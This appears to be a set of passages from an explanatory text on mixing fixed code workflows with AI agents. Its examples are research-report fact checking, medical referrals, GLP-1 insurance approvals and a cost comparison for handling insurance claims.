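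In open-ended research, each finding determines what to look for next, so a fixed path would exclude most of what makes the work useful. An agent that can only read can do little direct harm, but a false statement in its report looks like a true one, and there is no test to run that would tell them apart. Luo and colleagues found few wrong statements in the financial memos they checked, yet more than a third of the memos contained at least one. A mixed design lets the agent search freely, then has ordinary code send every statement and its cited source to a separate model call for comparison. The agent can't skip this check because the code runs it. The check can't find sources the agent overlooked, so the agent's freedom to search still matters for completeness.

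A doctor's referral to a specialist combines routine steps with a judgement that can be fatal if wrong. Code can confirm that the letter names a patient, find the right clinic and book an appointment, while a model can read the letter for signs of an urgent illness. Mistakes may go unnoticed for months. Pan and colleagues found a similar delay in the medical insurance system, whose developers learn of errors only through financial losses or late approvals for patients.

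Trooskens and colleagues sketch a mixed design for deciding whether an insurer should approve a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's records. Code then approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient is obese and earlier treatments have failed, and otherwise refuses it. An implausible blood-sugar value sends the case to a person, although the approval rule doesn't use that value. If the model overlooks the diabetes diagnosis, the code may refuse a drug the patient should get, and checking whether the blood-sugar value is plausible won't catch that mistake.

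The design of a referral system should reflect how much worse it is to miss an urgent illness than to carry out an unnecessary urgent review. If an unnecessary review costs 30 euros of a clinician's time and a missed urgent illness costs the equivalent of 300,000 euros, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an illness is above one in 10,000. The model could therefore be allowed to move a patient up the queue, while only a clinician could move one down or refuse the referral. An agent could gather missing test results within this workflow, provided it could not close the case.

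### Splitting the claims between designs

The insurer can also choose a design for each kind of claim. Suppose the agent is exactly as accurate as the workflow on the 800 ordinary claims. Of the 200 unusual ones, 100 are merely complicated, such as one email for two travellers, and 100 involve disputed events. The agent gets 2% of the complicated claims wrong and 20% of the disputed ones. Staff still cost 20 euros per claim and make no mistakes.

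| Arrangement | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Agent for everything | 25,952 euros |
| Workflow for ordinary claims, staff for the rest | 21,152 euros |
| Workflow for ordinary claims, agent for complicated ones, staff for disputed ones | 19,952 euros |

The mixed arrangement is the cheapest of the three, but it needs a reliable way to tell complicated claims from disputed ones. If ten disputed claims reach the agent by mistake, they add 600 euros to the cost, which is half of what the mixed arrangement saves compared with the second.

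Even without such mistakes, the saving is only 1,200 euros, because most of the cost comes from wrong payments on ordinary claims. Replacing the moderate checks at steps 1 and 5 with the near-perfect outside checks would lower the workflow's error rate from 5.4% to 3.4% and save about 6,400 euros. With these figures, the insurer gains more by improving the checks on the policy number and the receipts than by choosing who handles the unusual claims.
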